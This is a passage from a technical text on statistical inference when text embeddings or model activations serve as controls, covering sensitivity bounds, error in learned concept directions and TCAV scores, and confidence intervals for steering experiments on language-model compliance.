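If users were equally polite in both topics, the weights would be correct without the topic, so every entry in the fourth column would be zero. The bias would then be zero too, however poorly the embedding predicted compliance. It would also be zero if the model complied equally often in both topics. An embedding is therefore good enough if it preserves either the expected outcome or the balancing weight, even if it discards much else.

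But it has to preserve one of them almost exactly. In the example, the topic would explain only 1.4% of the variation in compliance that remains after accounting for politeness. A researcher who ranked embeddings by how well they predict compliance might hardly notice that one left out the topic, but the resulting bias is larger than the effect because the topic is so closely related to politeness.

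*Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a simulation study of text embeddings as controls, recommends choosing a model by how well it fits the nuisance functions, for example by its out-of-sample error in predicting the outcome. This is better than choosing the model with the most appealing effect estimate, but outcome error measures only one of the two factors. Training the embedding on the outcome has the same weakness. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024), which uses embeddings of work histories, warns that tuning an embedding to predict wages can leave an arbitrarily large bias unless it recovers the exact relationship between history and wage.

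A researcher should therefore also measure the error in the weights. Nobody observes the true weights, but a quantity called the Riesz loss makes the comparison possible without them. For a yes-or-no concept it is the average of

α(D, X)² − 2[α(1, X) − α(0, X)].

This average equals the mean squared error of α as an estimate of α\*, minus a constant that is the same for every embedding. The embedding with the lower loss on held-out data therefore gives the more accurate weights. In the example, the lowest possible loss is −4 without the topic and −6.25 with it, a difference that is much easier to see than the 1.4% in the outcome.

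A larger embedding may still omit information the comparison needs. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) studies documents that mix K topics and in which the choice of words doesn't depend on position. Under these assumptions, averages of suitable word embeddings with at least K − 1 dimensions preserve the mixture of topics, and controlling for such an average is equivalent to controlling for the mixture. Further dimensions add nothing. The adjustment works only if the mixture captures the confounding. It would fail if the model's refusals depended on a "not" that leaves the topic unchanged. Embeddings from current language models are not simple averages of word vectors and may retain more, but their size alone doesn't show whether they retain what the comparison needs.

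### What the interval covers with a frozen embedding

A frozen embedding is one that the researcher fixed in advance or trained on other data. Used as the controls, it gives an ordinary DML problem, and under the usual conditions the 95% interval covers θ_X in about 95% of repeated studies. It also covers θ\* at that rate if the gap between the two is small compared with the standard error. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues call this property target adaptivity:

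√n(θ\* − θ_X) → 0 as the sample size n grows.

The product of the two error sizes only needs to be small compared with 1/√n. DML requires the same of the errors in its nuisance functions, but those errors usually shrink as the sample grows, whereas a larger sample does not restore information missing from a frozen embedding. In the topic example, 400 requests give a standard error of 3.3 points, so the 6-point gap is 1.8 standard errors and the interval contains the true effect about 56% of the time. With 10,000 requests, the gap is nine standard errors and the interval almost never contains the true effect.

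The researcher cannot reliably check target adaptivity from the outcomes, labels and embeddings. That would require learning g\* and α\* from the full content, which the embedding was meant to avoid. A narrow interval is not evidence of target adaptivity, because a coarse embedding often gives smaller weights and a smaller standard error but more bias.

### Bounding the full-information effect

If the gap may matter, the researcher can state how much information might be missing and calculate how far it could move the effect. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived the formula for confounders that nobody recorded. The same formula applies to information that an embedding discards, so one analysis can allow for both a blurred topic and a system message missing from the log. It rewrites the identity as

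θ\* − θ_X = ρ · C_Y · C_D · S,

where

C_Y² = E[(g\* − g_X)²] / E[(Y − g_X)²],

C_D² = E[(α\* − α_X)²] / E[α_X²],

S² = E[(Y − g_X)²] · E[α_X²],

and ρ measures how closely the two errors move together. If the researcher can defend upper limits for the sizes of the first three factors, θ\* lies within

θ_X ± ρ · C_Y · C_D · S.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the topic example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Alignment of the outcome error with the weight error, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
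| C_Y² | Share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the missing information would explain | 0.014 |
| C_D² | Relative increase in the average squared weight if the researcher added the missing information | 0.56 |
| S | Typical size of the outcome residual times typical size of the balancing weight | 0.67 |

Only S can be estimated from the observed outcomes, labels and embeddings. S falls when the controls explain more of the outcome. It rises when they explain more of the variation in politeness, because less of that variation is then left for estimating the effect.

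Missing information can be closely related to both the concept and the outcome without causing bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of a standard normal variable U, with D = U² and Y = θD + U. Leaving out U causes no bias because U² and U are uncorrelated. With a real log, a researcher seldom knows enough to rule out alignment, so ρ = 1 is the cautious choice. It is not necessarily too cautious, because if the observed residuals are normal with constant variance, some possible confounder always reaches the bound.

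The second strength is commonly expressed on two scales, C_D² and s. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes an application of the formula at Booking.com, uses s, the share of the variation in the full-information weight that the missing variables explain. The two scales are related by C_D² = s/(1 − s). In the topic example, s is 0.36. For a slope in the partially linear model, s is the share of the remaining variation in politeness that the missing information would explain.

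The requirement is strict. Suppose S = 1, ρ = 1 and both squared factors are 0.05. The bias could then be as large as √0.05 × √0.05 × 1 = 0.05, or five percentage points. If the standard error is 0.01, roughly what 10,000 requests give when S = 1, that is five standard errors, and in the worst case the usual interval would contain θ\* about 0.1% of the time. To keep the worst-case bias to a quarter of a standard error, where coverage is still 94%, both squared factors would have to be at most 0.0025.

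Suppose the estimate is 8 points, with a usual interval of 6 to 10 and a sensitivity region of 3 to 13. The ends of this region are also estimates, because θ_X and S come from data. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues derive standard errors for the ends and move each one outwards by 1.645 standard errors, which allows a 5% chance of error on each side. If those standard errors are about one point, the bounds are 1.4 and 14.6. Because θ\* can't be near both ends of a region this wide, the two bounds together form a 95% interval, provided the assumed limits hold. For a region that is narrow compared with the standard error, the multiplier should be 1.96.

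The effect in this example stays positive, and the robustness value measures how much missing information would change that. It is the common value of C_Y² and s at which the confidence bound reaches a chosen threshold. With ρ = 1 and a threshold of zero, the robustness value here is about 6.2%. A reader who thinks that account standing or system messages could explain more than 6.2% of both politeness and compliance should not accept the sign of the effect.

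### Calibrating the bound by deleting observed information

It is hard to judge in the abstract whether 5% is a lot. A practical benchmark is to delete something the researcher does have, such as a record of each user's earlier conversations, refit both functions, and measure how much worse they get on held-out data. Let R² be the share of the outcome variation that the outcome model explains and L the Riesz loss. The relative gains from the deleted record are

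G_Y = (R²_full − R²_reduced) / (1 − R²_full),

G_D = (L_reduced − L_full) / (−L_reduced).

If the information missing from the embedding is k times as strong as the record, the researcher sets C_Y² to kG_Y and s to kG_D. For example, if deleting the record lowers R² from 0.30 to 0.28 and raises the Riesz loss from −5.0 to −4.8, then G_Y is 2.9% and G_D is 4.2%. With S = 1 and ρ = 1, missing information as strong as the record could cause a bias of 3.5 points, and information twice as strong could cause 7.2. The lower confidence bound on the 8-point estimate would stay above zero with the smaller bias but fall below zero with the larger one.

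This comparison helps with the judgment but cannot replace it. The text may already reveal much of what is in the record, in which case deleting only the record understates how important that information is. System messages may also affect compliance far more than anything in a user's history. Estimation noise sometimes makes the weights look better after the deletion, which leaves no benchmark at all. It is therefore worth deleting several parts of the input and reporting all the results.

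### Tuning the embedding on the same data

Researchers often adapt an embedding to their data by retraining it, changing the prompt or choosing among layers. The interval for a frozen embedding then no longer applies, because a new sample would lead to a different embedding and therefore a different target. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues offer three procedures that restore valid inference.

| Procedure | Target | Price |
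|---|---|---|
| A menu fixed in advance | The effect implied by the best outcome function and best weight function that the whole menu can express | The fitted functions must approach those best functions fast enough |
| Tuning with a joint loss | The average of the targets of the embeddings chosen in the different folds | The target depends on the data, and the fitted functions must converge as the sample grows |
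| Tuning on a held-out sample | The target of the embedding frozen after tuning | Fewer data remain for the estimate |

With a fixed menu, the researcher lists every encoder (the network that produces an embedding) and every prediction model that the analysis may use. Within each set of training folds, the researcher trains one encoder to predict the outcome and another to minimise the Riesz loss, then computes the score on the fold left out. The encoders may differ between folds because the target depends only on the menu. However, the best function may combine several encoders, so a procedure that picks only one may never approach it. Star aggregation helps by mixing candidates. The researcher finds the candidate with the lowest loss, then mixes it with whichever other candidate lowers the loss most. This reduces the error added by searching a long menu, but the menu must still contain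 candidates that come close to the best functions.

Joint-loss tuning uses one embedding for both functions. In each set of training folds, the researcher minimises

prediction error / V_Y + Riesz loss / V_α,

where V_Y and V_α are fixed numbers that put the two losses on comparable scales. Without them, recording compliance in percentage points instead of fractions could change which embedding wins. The fitted functions may converge at any speed, but they do have to converge. If several embeddings have nearly the same loss, different folds may choose embeddings that give different predictions, so the researcher should compare the predictions and estimates across folds. Choosing one recipe from several for all folds may also require a wider interval.

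The company can tune embeddings however it likes if it does so on a held-out sample. For example, it could set aside 30% of its users, then search over prompts and inspect the results on their requests. It would choose one embedding that predicts compliance well and another that gives accurate weights, freeze both, and use them together as the controls for the remaining users. The bias is then at most the outcome error of the first embedding times the weight error of the second. The standard error grows by about 12% if the company sets aside a fifth of the data and 41% if it sets aside half. Swapping the two samples and averaging the results would recover the lost precision, but this is not valid in general because the two samples may lead to embeddings with different targets.

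For a large log, the held-out sample is usually the easiest choice to defend, because its validity does not depend on how a large network behaves during training. With only a few hundred labelled texts, holding some out may leave too little data, and a frozen embedding may be better than any tuning. In every case the interval covers the target in the table, so the researcher still needs the sensitivity bound to draw conclusions about θ\*.

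### An application to product demand

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applied the whole procedure to clothing and shoes sold on Amazon. They used 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 products and resampled by product. The treatment was the change in log price, and the outcome was a measure of demand based on sales rank. They drew the controls from product descriptions, images and tabular attributes such as brand, and used seven combinations of these sources.

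With frozen embeddings, the estimates ranged from −1.167 to −1.137. The full set of controls gave −1.143 (standard error 0.018), so a 1% price increase lowers the demand measure by about 1.1%. Tuning hardly changed the estimate, with the fixed menu and the joint loss both giving −1.129 and the held-out procedure giving −1.146 (standard error 0.022).

The practical question was whether demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% price increase reduces sales by more than 1%. On the sales-rank scale, that is an effect below −0.605. With ρ = 1, the robustness value was 13.2%, meaning that the missing information would have to account for 13.2% of both the residual variation in the outcome and the average squared full-information weight before the 90% upper confidence bound reached −0.605. Deleting the images and attributes gave benchmark gains of 0.17% for the outcome and 1.8% for the weight, so the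 missing information would have to be about 20 times as strong as the images and attributes.

This is good evidence that demand is elastic, but the size of the effect is less certain. If both shares were 5%, the sensitivity region would run from −1.309 to −0.949, far wider than the usual interval. The factor of 20 also comes from only one version of the analysis. With frozen embeddings and with joint-loss tuning, the text-only weights had the lower Riesz loss, so the benchmark did not exist. Agreement among the seven sets of controls cannot rule out a promotion that affects both prices and sales but appears in none of them.

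### Activations as controls

The application concerns product demand and includes no experiment on a language model's internals. Its true effect is unknown, so it cannot be used to check coverage. A hidden state is also a representation, so the identity, the sensitivity bound and the three tuning procedures can all apply to activations. The representation depends on the model, layer, token position and prompt. An estimate that controls for layer 12 therefore has a different target from one that controls for layer 20, and the two may differ for reasons other than chance.

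Two conditions are harder to meet than in the demand study. First, Z must be the content of a request apart from its politeness. If Z were the full text, it would fix the politeness, and no finite C_D would be large enough. Second, the controls must depend only on Z, but the activations for an unedited request also reflect its polite wording. The researcher may have to mask that wording before running the model.

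Even when the weights are finite, activations can make the bound very wide. In the earlier overlap example, S rises from 0.8 at a propensity of 0.5 to 1.8 at 0.05 and 5.7 at 0.005. With ρ = 1 and both squared factors at 0.05, the bias could be as large as 4, 9 and 28 points, respectively. An activation that nearly identifies the polite requests may leave out less information, but each percentage point it does leave out can add more bias.

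The identity also clarifies the disagreement over Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder, which learns controls from activations by predicting the outcome alone. If the deconfounder preserves the expected outcome exactly, θ_X equals θ\*, so predicting the outcome is enough. If it does so only approximately, the remaining error is multiplied by the error in the weights, and training doesn't account for the error in the weights. This supports Neubrander and colleagues' concern that such controls can miss features related to the concept. To address this, a researcher could add a second representation trained with the Riesz loss and tune on a held-out sample.

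Sometimes the embedding describes the text that the researcher changes, as when Chen and colleagues estimated the effects of prompts. The identity still holds if the company assigned the texts in the data at random and both the current and new texts resemble them. The balancing weight is then a text's frequency under the new policy minus its frequency under the current one, divided by its frequency in the data. The embedding preserves the effect if it retains either everything that matters for the response or everything that the policy changes. Suppose a company makes its prompts more polite and changes nothing else. If the embedding discards tone, the old and new prompts have the same distribution of embeddings, so the representation-specific target is zero regardless of the true effect or how well the embedding predicts responses.

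## Accounting for error in the learned concept direction

An orthogonal score does not generally protect against error in the concept direction. The direction defines the treatment, both in steering and in a slope on a concept coordinate, so an error in it changes which effect is estimated, and no second factor shrinks that error. By contrast, a coarse embedding does little harm if it preserves either the expected outcome or the balancing weight, because the resulting bias depends on the product of the errors in those two quantities.

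### A small angle can matter a lot

Suppose the outcome responds linearly to the activation. Let u be the politeness direction that the researcher intends to use, with length one. The learned direction d̂ also has length one but is off by an angle φ:

d̂ = u cos φ + w sin φ,

where w is a vector of length one at right angles to u. Let b∥ be the effect of one unit along u and b⊥ the effect of one unit along w. Steering one unit along d̂ then has the effect b∥ cos φ + b⊥ sin φ, which differs from the intended effect by

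b∥(cos φ − 1) + b⊥ sin φ.

With φ = 20°, b∥ = 1 and b⊥ = 2, the difference is −0.06 + 0.68, or about 0.62, so the researcher measures an effect of about 1.62 instead of 1. For small angles, the b∥ term shrinks with the square of the angle, but the b⊥ term shrinks only in proportion to the angle. The table gives the change for b∥ = 1.

| Angle | b⊥ = 0 | b⊥ = 2 | b⊥ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | −0.004 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
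| 10° | −0.02 | 0.33 | −0.36 |
| 20° | −0.06 | 0.62 | −0.74 |
| 40° | −0.23 | 1.05 | −1.52 |

The effect changes sign in the bottom right cell. It is plausible for b⊥ to be larger than b∥. Braun cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment also lowered refusal rates for harmful requests. If the polite training texts are also more cheerful than the plain ones, w contains sentiment, which may affect compliance more than courtesy does.

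DML doesn't remove this error. If the outcome is linear in the activation, Sood's slope on the concept coordinate, with the rest of the activation held fixed, is exactly b∥ cos φ + b⊥ sin φ. Even with perfect nuisance functions and an unlimited log, DML would therefore give a very precise estimate of 1.62. Orthogonality protects only against errors in the nuisance functions for a given treatment, but rotating the direction changes the estimand, at a rate of b⊥ per radian.

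Econometricians have studied a related problem, in which the main analysis treats a variable produced by machine learning as data. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo (2023), in *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors*, add a correction to the orthogonal score for the error in the learned variable. This correction is generally not zero, so standard DML intervals are generally invalid. In one of their simulations, the DML standard errors were too small and coverage stayed well below 95% at every sample size, while the corrected intervals came close to 95% with 500 or 1,000 observations. In another, the DML standard errors were usually too large. The learned variable was a control in both simulations, so the size of the problem may differ for a learned treatment. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion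 for learned outcomes, such as a judging model's verdicts.

Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo also note that no correction is needed when the sample used to learn the variable is much larger than the sample in the main analysis. Studies of concept directions tend to use a much smaller sample for learning, with perhaps 100 training pairs and thousands of test requests.

### How much directions vary between samples

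A concept activation vector (CAV) is a concept direction that separates examples of a concept, such as images of stripes, from randomly chosen examples. Researchers usually get it from a linear classifier, but they can also use the difference between the means of the two sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that another variant, the pattern-based CAV, reduces to this difference of means.

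In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, presented at ICML, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measured how much the vector changes across new draws of random examples, using its variance summed over coordinates. They proved that this variance falls as 1/N for several methods, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments covered image classifiers, an income model, text models and models that combine images and text. At each N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 vectors on separate random draws and repeated this ten times.

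The measured variance fell in every setting, but not always toward zero. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b. For one layer of the image model ResNet-50, the fit was 7.24/N + 0.01 for the difference of means, 7.71/N + 0.10 for logistic regression and 3.01/N + 0.49 for a support vector machine, another linear classifier. At N = 300, the constant b makes up about 80% of the fitted variance for logistic regression and nearly all of it for the support vector machine. In this layer, the 1/N rule describes the difference of means much better than the two classifiers.

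The theorems also hold the concept examples fixed. For a difference of means with n concept examples, the full variance is

tr(Σ_concept)/n + tr(Σ_random)/N,

where each trace is the variance of one group's activations summed over all coordinates. The theory covers only the second term. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in a widely used image collection has about 50 examples. If the two groups are equally spread out and N is 1,000, the omitted term is 20 times as large as the one that the theory covers. In an appendix they vary the number of concept examples instead and find that larger sets give more stable directions, so the omitted term matters in practice too.

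Braun's results for language models allow a rough estimate of the full error. Braun compared directions from 100 pairs with a reference direction from 500 pairs, which included the same 100. Let ρ be the variance of a 100-pair direction, summed over coordinates, divided by the squared length of the direction that unlimited pairs would give. If the noise spreads over many dimensions, the squared cosine between the 100-pair and 500-pair directions is about (1 + ρ/5)/(1 + ρ). A behaviour that just reaches Braun's cosine of 0.9 therefore has ρ ≈ 0.31. Two directions from separate sets of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.76, an angle of 40 degrees. Each would be about 29 degrees from the unlimited-pair direction.

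Most of the behaviours Braun studied did better than this at 100 pairs. However, the directions for behaviours that were hard to steer needed more pairs to stabilise, so the error tends to be largest where the effects are weak or inconsistent.

### Why a TCAV score can stay unstable

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses such a vector to ask whether a concept matters for a prediction. Let h(x) be the activation for input x, let g turn an activation into the model's score for a class such as "zebra", and let v be the concept vector. The sensitivity of input x is

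S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.8 for stripes means that a small step along the stripes direction raises the zebra score for 80% of zebra images. It gives no information about how much the zebra score rises.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the sensitivity S(x) also falls as 1/N, because S(x) is linear in the concept direction v. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in v can flip the sign of S(x) for such an input, and each flip changes the score by the same amount, however small the change in S(x).

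Suppose that, for the direction learned from unlimited training examples, 60% of zebra images have clearly positive sensitivity, 20% clearly negative, and 20% exactly zero. All the images share the same learned direction, so the sensitivities at zero may all become positive or all become negative together. If they do, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 from one training run to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.1 regardless of the number of zebra images.

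Few inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, and for the rest the estimated sign eventually settles as the number of random examples grows. If the true sensitivity is 0.05 times the standard deviation that a single random example contributes, the sign is right 69% of the time with 100 examples, 84% with 400 and almost always with 10,000. Some of the plateaus might therefore disappear with far more than the 300 examples that Wenkmann and Garreau used.

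In one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, some of the instability in the TCAV score probably came from concept directions that were still varying, so borderline inputs may not be the whole explanation. The fitted variance of the score levelled off at 0.023 (a standard deviation of 15 percentage points) with logistic regression, but near zero with the difference of means. The variation in the directions also levelled off with logistic regression but not with the difference of means.

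### Whether to split the examples

The usual remedy is to divide the random examples into several sets, train a direction on each, and average the TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this because averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. For steering, where the direction itself matters, they instead recommend putting all the examples into one difference of means.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice on TCAV scores. They treat the concept examples as random too and point out that directions learned from smaller sets of examples are noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. The table applies their normal model to the positive-or-negative vote of a single input. The positive input has a sensitivity two standard errors above zero when all the examples are used to learn one direction.

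| Input | One direction from all examples | Average over ten directions, each from a tenth of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.50 | Mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.16 |
| Positive | Mean 0.98, standard deviation 0.15 | Mean 0.74, standard deviation 0.14 |

Splitting helps greatly with neutral inputs. For the positive input, it barely reduces the variation and introduces a large bias, so a researcher who sees a stable 0.74 may wrongly conclude that the concept's influence is mixed.

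Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard vote with a gradual one. They train one direction on all the examples, estimate its covariance matrix Σ, and give each input the score

Φ(S(x)/τ(x)), with τ(x)² = zᵀΣz and z = ∇g(h(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about a half. Under their model and a flat prior, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. It still varies for neutral inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.50 for the hard vote. A second version matches the average of the split method with about a third less variance.

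Researchers who want to estimate the size of a concept effect can avoid the problem by averaging the sensitivities instead of their signs, or by measuring the steering effect directly. In that case, both papers support using a single direction trained on all the examples.

### This direction or directions like it

A researcher has to decide whether the claim concerns one particular vector or the procedure that produces such vectors.

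| Claim | What a repeated study would draw again | How to get the interval |
|---|---|---|
| This vector raises compliance | Test requests and answers | Train on one sample, freeze the vector, test on another sample |
| Vectors made this way raise compliance on average | Test requests, answers, training pairs, seeds and tuning | Repeat or bootstrap the whole pipeline |
| The next vector made this way will raise compliance | As in the row above, plus the new vector | Prediction interval from several retrained vectors |

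The confidence interval for a frozen direction needs no term for training error, provided the researcher fixes the vector, layer, steering strength and sign before seeing the test requests. If the same requests are used to train and test the direction, it can fit their peculiarities and look more effective than it is. A company that retrains the vector on all its data after the test ships a different vector from the one it tested. Training a separate direction in each fold doesn't solve this mismatch, because the estimate then averages over several vectors.

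Suppose the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. The evaluation error, which comes from the test requests and the sampled answers, has a standard deviation of 0.02. The true effects of independently retrained directions have a standard deviation of 0.05. The half-width of the interval for the frozen direction is

1.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04,

and for the procedure it is

1.96 × √(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11.

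The interval runs from 4 to 12 points for the frozen direction and from about −3 to 19 for the procedure that learns it. Only the first interval excludes zero, so a researcher can be confident that this vector raises compliance without knowing whether the procedure usually produces vectors that do.

Training ten directions on ten separate sets of pairs and averaging their effects would reduce the half-width for the procedure to about 0.05, or slightly more to allow for estimating the spread from only ten values. The effect of the next vector would remain much less certain because that vector has its own training error. A 95% prediction interval for its effect would extend about 0.11 on each side if based on the average of ten, or about 0.14 if based on the original vector alone.

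### Bootstrapping the whole pipeline

Few researchers have ten separate sets of pairs. A bootstrap imitates them by resampling the pairs they do have.

1. Draw training pairs with replacement. If several pairs are rewordings of one request, draw the requests and keep their pairs together.
2. Rerun every step that used the pairs, including any choice of layer or strength, and train a new direction.
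3. Draw test requests with replacement and measure the new direction's effect on them.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and use the middle 95% of the effects, or their standard deviation, for the interval.

With 200 repetitions and 400 test requests, step 3 requires 80,000 steered answers, although the unsteered answers can be reused. To generate fewer answers, the researcher can measure perhaps 30 resampled directions on the same test requests, estimate the variance of their effects, and add it to the ordinary evaluation variance. Some of the estimated variance is noise from sampling the answers, which the researcher should subtract before adding the rest.

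The two variances have to be added on the scale of the effect. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study on steering models towards particular languages, resamples both the steering subspace and the evaluation prompts. It then combines a stability score for each into a weighted average, which may help to rank methods but isn't a confidence interval.

For a difference of means there is a shortcut that needs no retraining. Let Δh_j be the activation difference for pair j, α the steering strength and ḡ the gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation, averaged over the test requests. For moderate strengths the effect is about αḡ · d̂, and d̂ is the average of the Δh_j. The direction therefore adds a standard error of

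SD(αḡ · Δh_j)/√m,

where m is the number of pairs. If the projected differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are 100 pairs, this gives the 0.05 used above. Schnoor and colleagues project the covariance of the direction onto each input's gradient in the same way. The shortcut requires an outcome with a gradient, such as the log-odds of a particular next token, so it does not apply directly to a judge's verdict on a long answer. If the researcher rescales the direction to length one, the formula also has to account for the rescaling.

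Sood acknowledges that treating the concept subspace as fixed ignores its sampling error when there are few pairs. Sood considers formal inference for both stages challenging and suggests a bootstrap that re-estimates the subspace and reruns DML on each resample.

A bootstrap resample of the log contains copies of the same request. If one copy trains the nuisance functions while another is in the held-out fold, the overfitting bias returns, so all copies of a request belong in the same fold. Eigenvectors also have no natural sign, and a subspace with several dimensions has no natural axes. A politeness coordinate may therefore point one way in one resample and the opposite way in the next, so that the slopes average to zero. Researchers can avoid this by computing the same concrete quantity in every resample, such as the predicted change in compliance for the average difference between a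 polite and a plain request.

### Few pairs in many dimensions

Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo call the theoretical justification of the bootstrap "delicate" when machine learning generates the regressors. For concept directions, this problem arises when the direction is estimated from few pairs in thousands of dimensions.

If the researcher uses 30 pairs instead of 100 for the behaviour that just reaches Braun's 0.9, ρ becomes about 1, and the learned direction is about 45 degrees from the ideal direction, the one that unlimited pairs would give. A bootstrap direction contains the noise of the original 30 pairs plus a similar amount from the resampling, so it is about 55 degrees from the ideal. If every direction is rescaled to length one, the component along the ideal direction is about 0.70 for the original and 0.57 for the bootstrap directions. If that component produces the whole effect,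 the bootstrap effects centre almost a fifth below the original estimate, and the middle 95% of them is a poor confidence interval.

When there are more dimensions than examples, many linear classifiers can usually separate the two groups perfectly, and the regularization penalty determines which direction is returned. A bootstrap sample of 30 pairs contains only about 19 distinct ones, so it constrains the direction even less than the original sample does. Leading eigenvectors can also swap order between resamples if their eigenvalues are close.

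The bootstrap can work even when activations have many dimensions. If the concept direction is an unrescaled difference of means and the response is close to linear, the effect is an average of one number per pair, as in the shortcut above. Thirty pairs are then often enough for a reasonable interval, regardless of the activation's dimension.

Collecting more pairs, when possible, is the better remedy. Suppose the 0.05 in the earlier example comes from 100 pairs. Using 400 pairs would roughly halve that figure and reduce the half-width of the interval for the procedure from 0.11 to 0.06. Using four times as many test requests instead would reduce the half-width only to 0.10. If no more pairs are available, the researcher can still make a claim about the frozen direction.

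### What stability checks can detect

Many papers report how similar a direction stays when they resample the training data, usually as the cosine between the original direction and its bootstrap copies. The scale of this cosine is misleading. If the two groups of texts don't differ, a difference-of-means direction is pure noise, but in many dimensions its cosine with its bootstrap copies is still about 0.71, because every copy reuses the same texts.

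Sood's check on random halves of the pairs is more informative, because two directions of pure noise then have a cosine near zero. The result also converts into an error for the full sample. For a difference of means with a split-half cosine of c,

ρ = (1/c − 1)/2,

and the cosine between the full-sample direction and the ideal one is 1/√(1 + ρ). A split-half cosine of 0.8, for example, gives an angle of about 20 degrees.

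The angle must still be translated into a change in the effect. Even a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, which changes the effect by 0.57 in the example with b∥ = 1 and b⊥ = 2. If b⊥ is near zero, even a much larger angle changes the effect little. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector for five traits in two models. With ten random vectors per trait, steering changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible change. Most directions in a large activation space have little influence on a given trait, so the effect of an error depends on its direction.

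However, this is weak evidence that errors in a direction are harmless. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, 0.2 standard deviations is ten percentage points, which is more than the effect in the 400-request example. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compute each steering vector as a plain mean difference, and if that vector is long, adding a vector of length one hardly rotates it. In another of their tests, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 passed as equivalent. Under a linear response, two such vectors should have quite different effects unless both effects are small, so the test may have been insensitive. Unlike random errors, real training errors follow the ways the training texts vary, such as topic and sentiment, and the model may well respond to those.

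A researcher can settle this for a particular study by steering with the directions from the two halves and comparing the effects. But resampling can't reveal an error that all the pairs share. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemical properties in a model's latent space, refitted its probes on 100 bootstrap samples and found median cosines close to 1 for nearly all properties. It warns that this shows the directions are robust, not that they are free of confounding. In the earlier example where the polite versions are also longer, every resampled direction includes length too, so even the procedure-level interval is centred on the combined effect of politeness and length.

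Domain differences also go undetected if all the pairs come from one domain. Sood gives the example of training on pairs of short synthetic emails to analyze long official messages. Detecting such errors requires different pairs. The researcher can write plain requests that are as long as the polite ones, or take pairs from the domain of the test requests, then train a second direction on the new pairs and compare its steering effect with the first direction's.

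## Intervals for steering and patching effects

Once a researcher has frozen a concept direction, the effect of steering with it is fairly easy to estimate because the model can process the same prompt with and without the direction, and nothing else has to differ. The same is true of patching. The confidence interval can still be too narrow, usually because the researcher counts related prompts as independent or stops the experiment when the result looks good.

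### Paired differences on held-out prompts

The 400-request example used the simplest valid design. For each test prompt i, the researcher computes Dᵢ, the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it, and bases the estimate and its standard error on these differences. The test prompts must not have been used to train the direction or to choose the layer, strength or sign.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this design to seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj split each behaviour's examples into three separate sets. For sycophancy, 900 examples were used to train the direction, 300 to choose the layer, and 300 for the final test. Raj then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that seemed to lower accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set tolerance of 1, 3 or 5 percentage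 points. All choices were then fixed, whatever the result of the final test. The 95% intervals came from a bootstrap of the paired differences.

A frozen setting passed the final test if the lower end of the interval for its effect was above zero and the lower end of the interval for each benchmark's change in accuracy stayed within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1 point, 37.5% of settings passed, rising to 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

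The first figure could be low even if most of those settings were harmless. Suppose steering leaves average accuracy unchanged but switches 4% of the answers between right and wrong. With 1,500 benchmark questions, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the interval lies about 1 point below the estimate. This harmless setting would fail a 1-point test on a single benchmark about half the time but almost always pass a 3-point test. The settings had also passed the same kind of test on the selection questions, some of them by luck that would not carry over to new questions.

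A paired difference between the steered and unsteered model includes the effect that any disturbance to the activations would have. Raj therefore also steered with random directions of the same length, and the learned directions had much larger effects. A researcher can also compute a paired difference between the learned and random directions by running both on the same prompts.

### Covariate adjustment without confounding

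A paired experiment has no confounding to remove, so DML adds nothing to identification, which is whether the causal effect of steering can be determined from the data at all.

The same is true if each prompt gets only one run and the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to apply steering. The propensity is then exactly 0.5, so if the outcome models are cross-fitted, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased no matter how poor those models are.

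Adjusting for covariates can still shorten the interval, but pairing is usually the easier way to gain precision. Suppose the model complies about half the time and the experiment is limited to 800 answers. Running 800 different requests once each, half of them with steering, gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Running 400 requests both with and without steering gives 2.3 points if the differences vary as in the earlier example. To match that without pairing, covariates would have to explain almost 60% of the variation in compliance. Pairing isn't always possible, though, for example when a human reader can't judge the second version of a letter without remembering the first.

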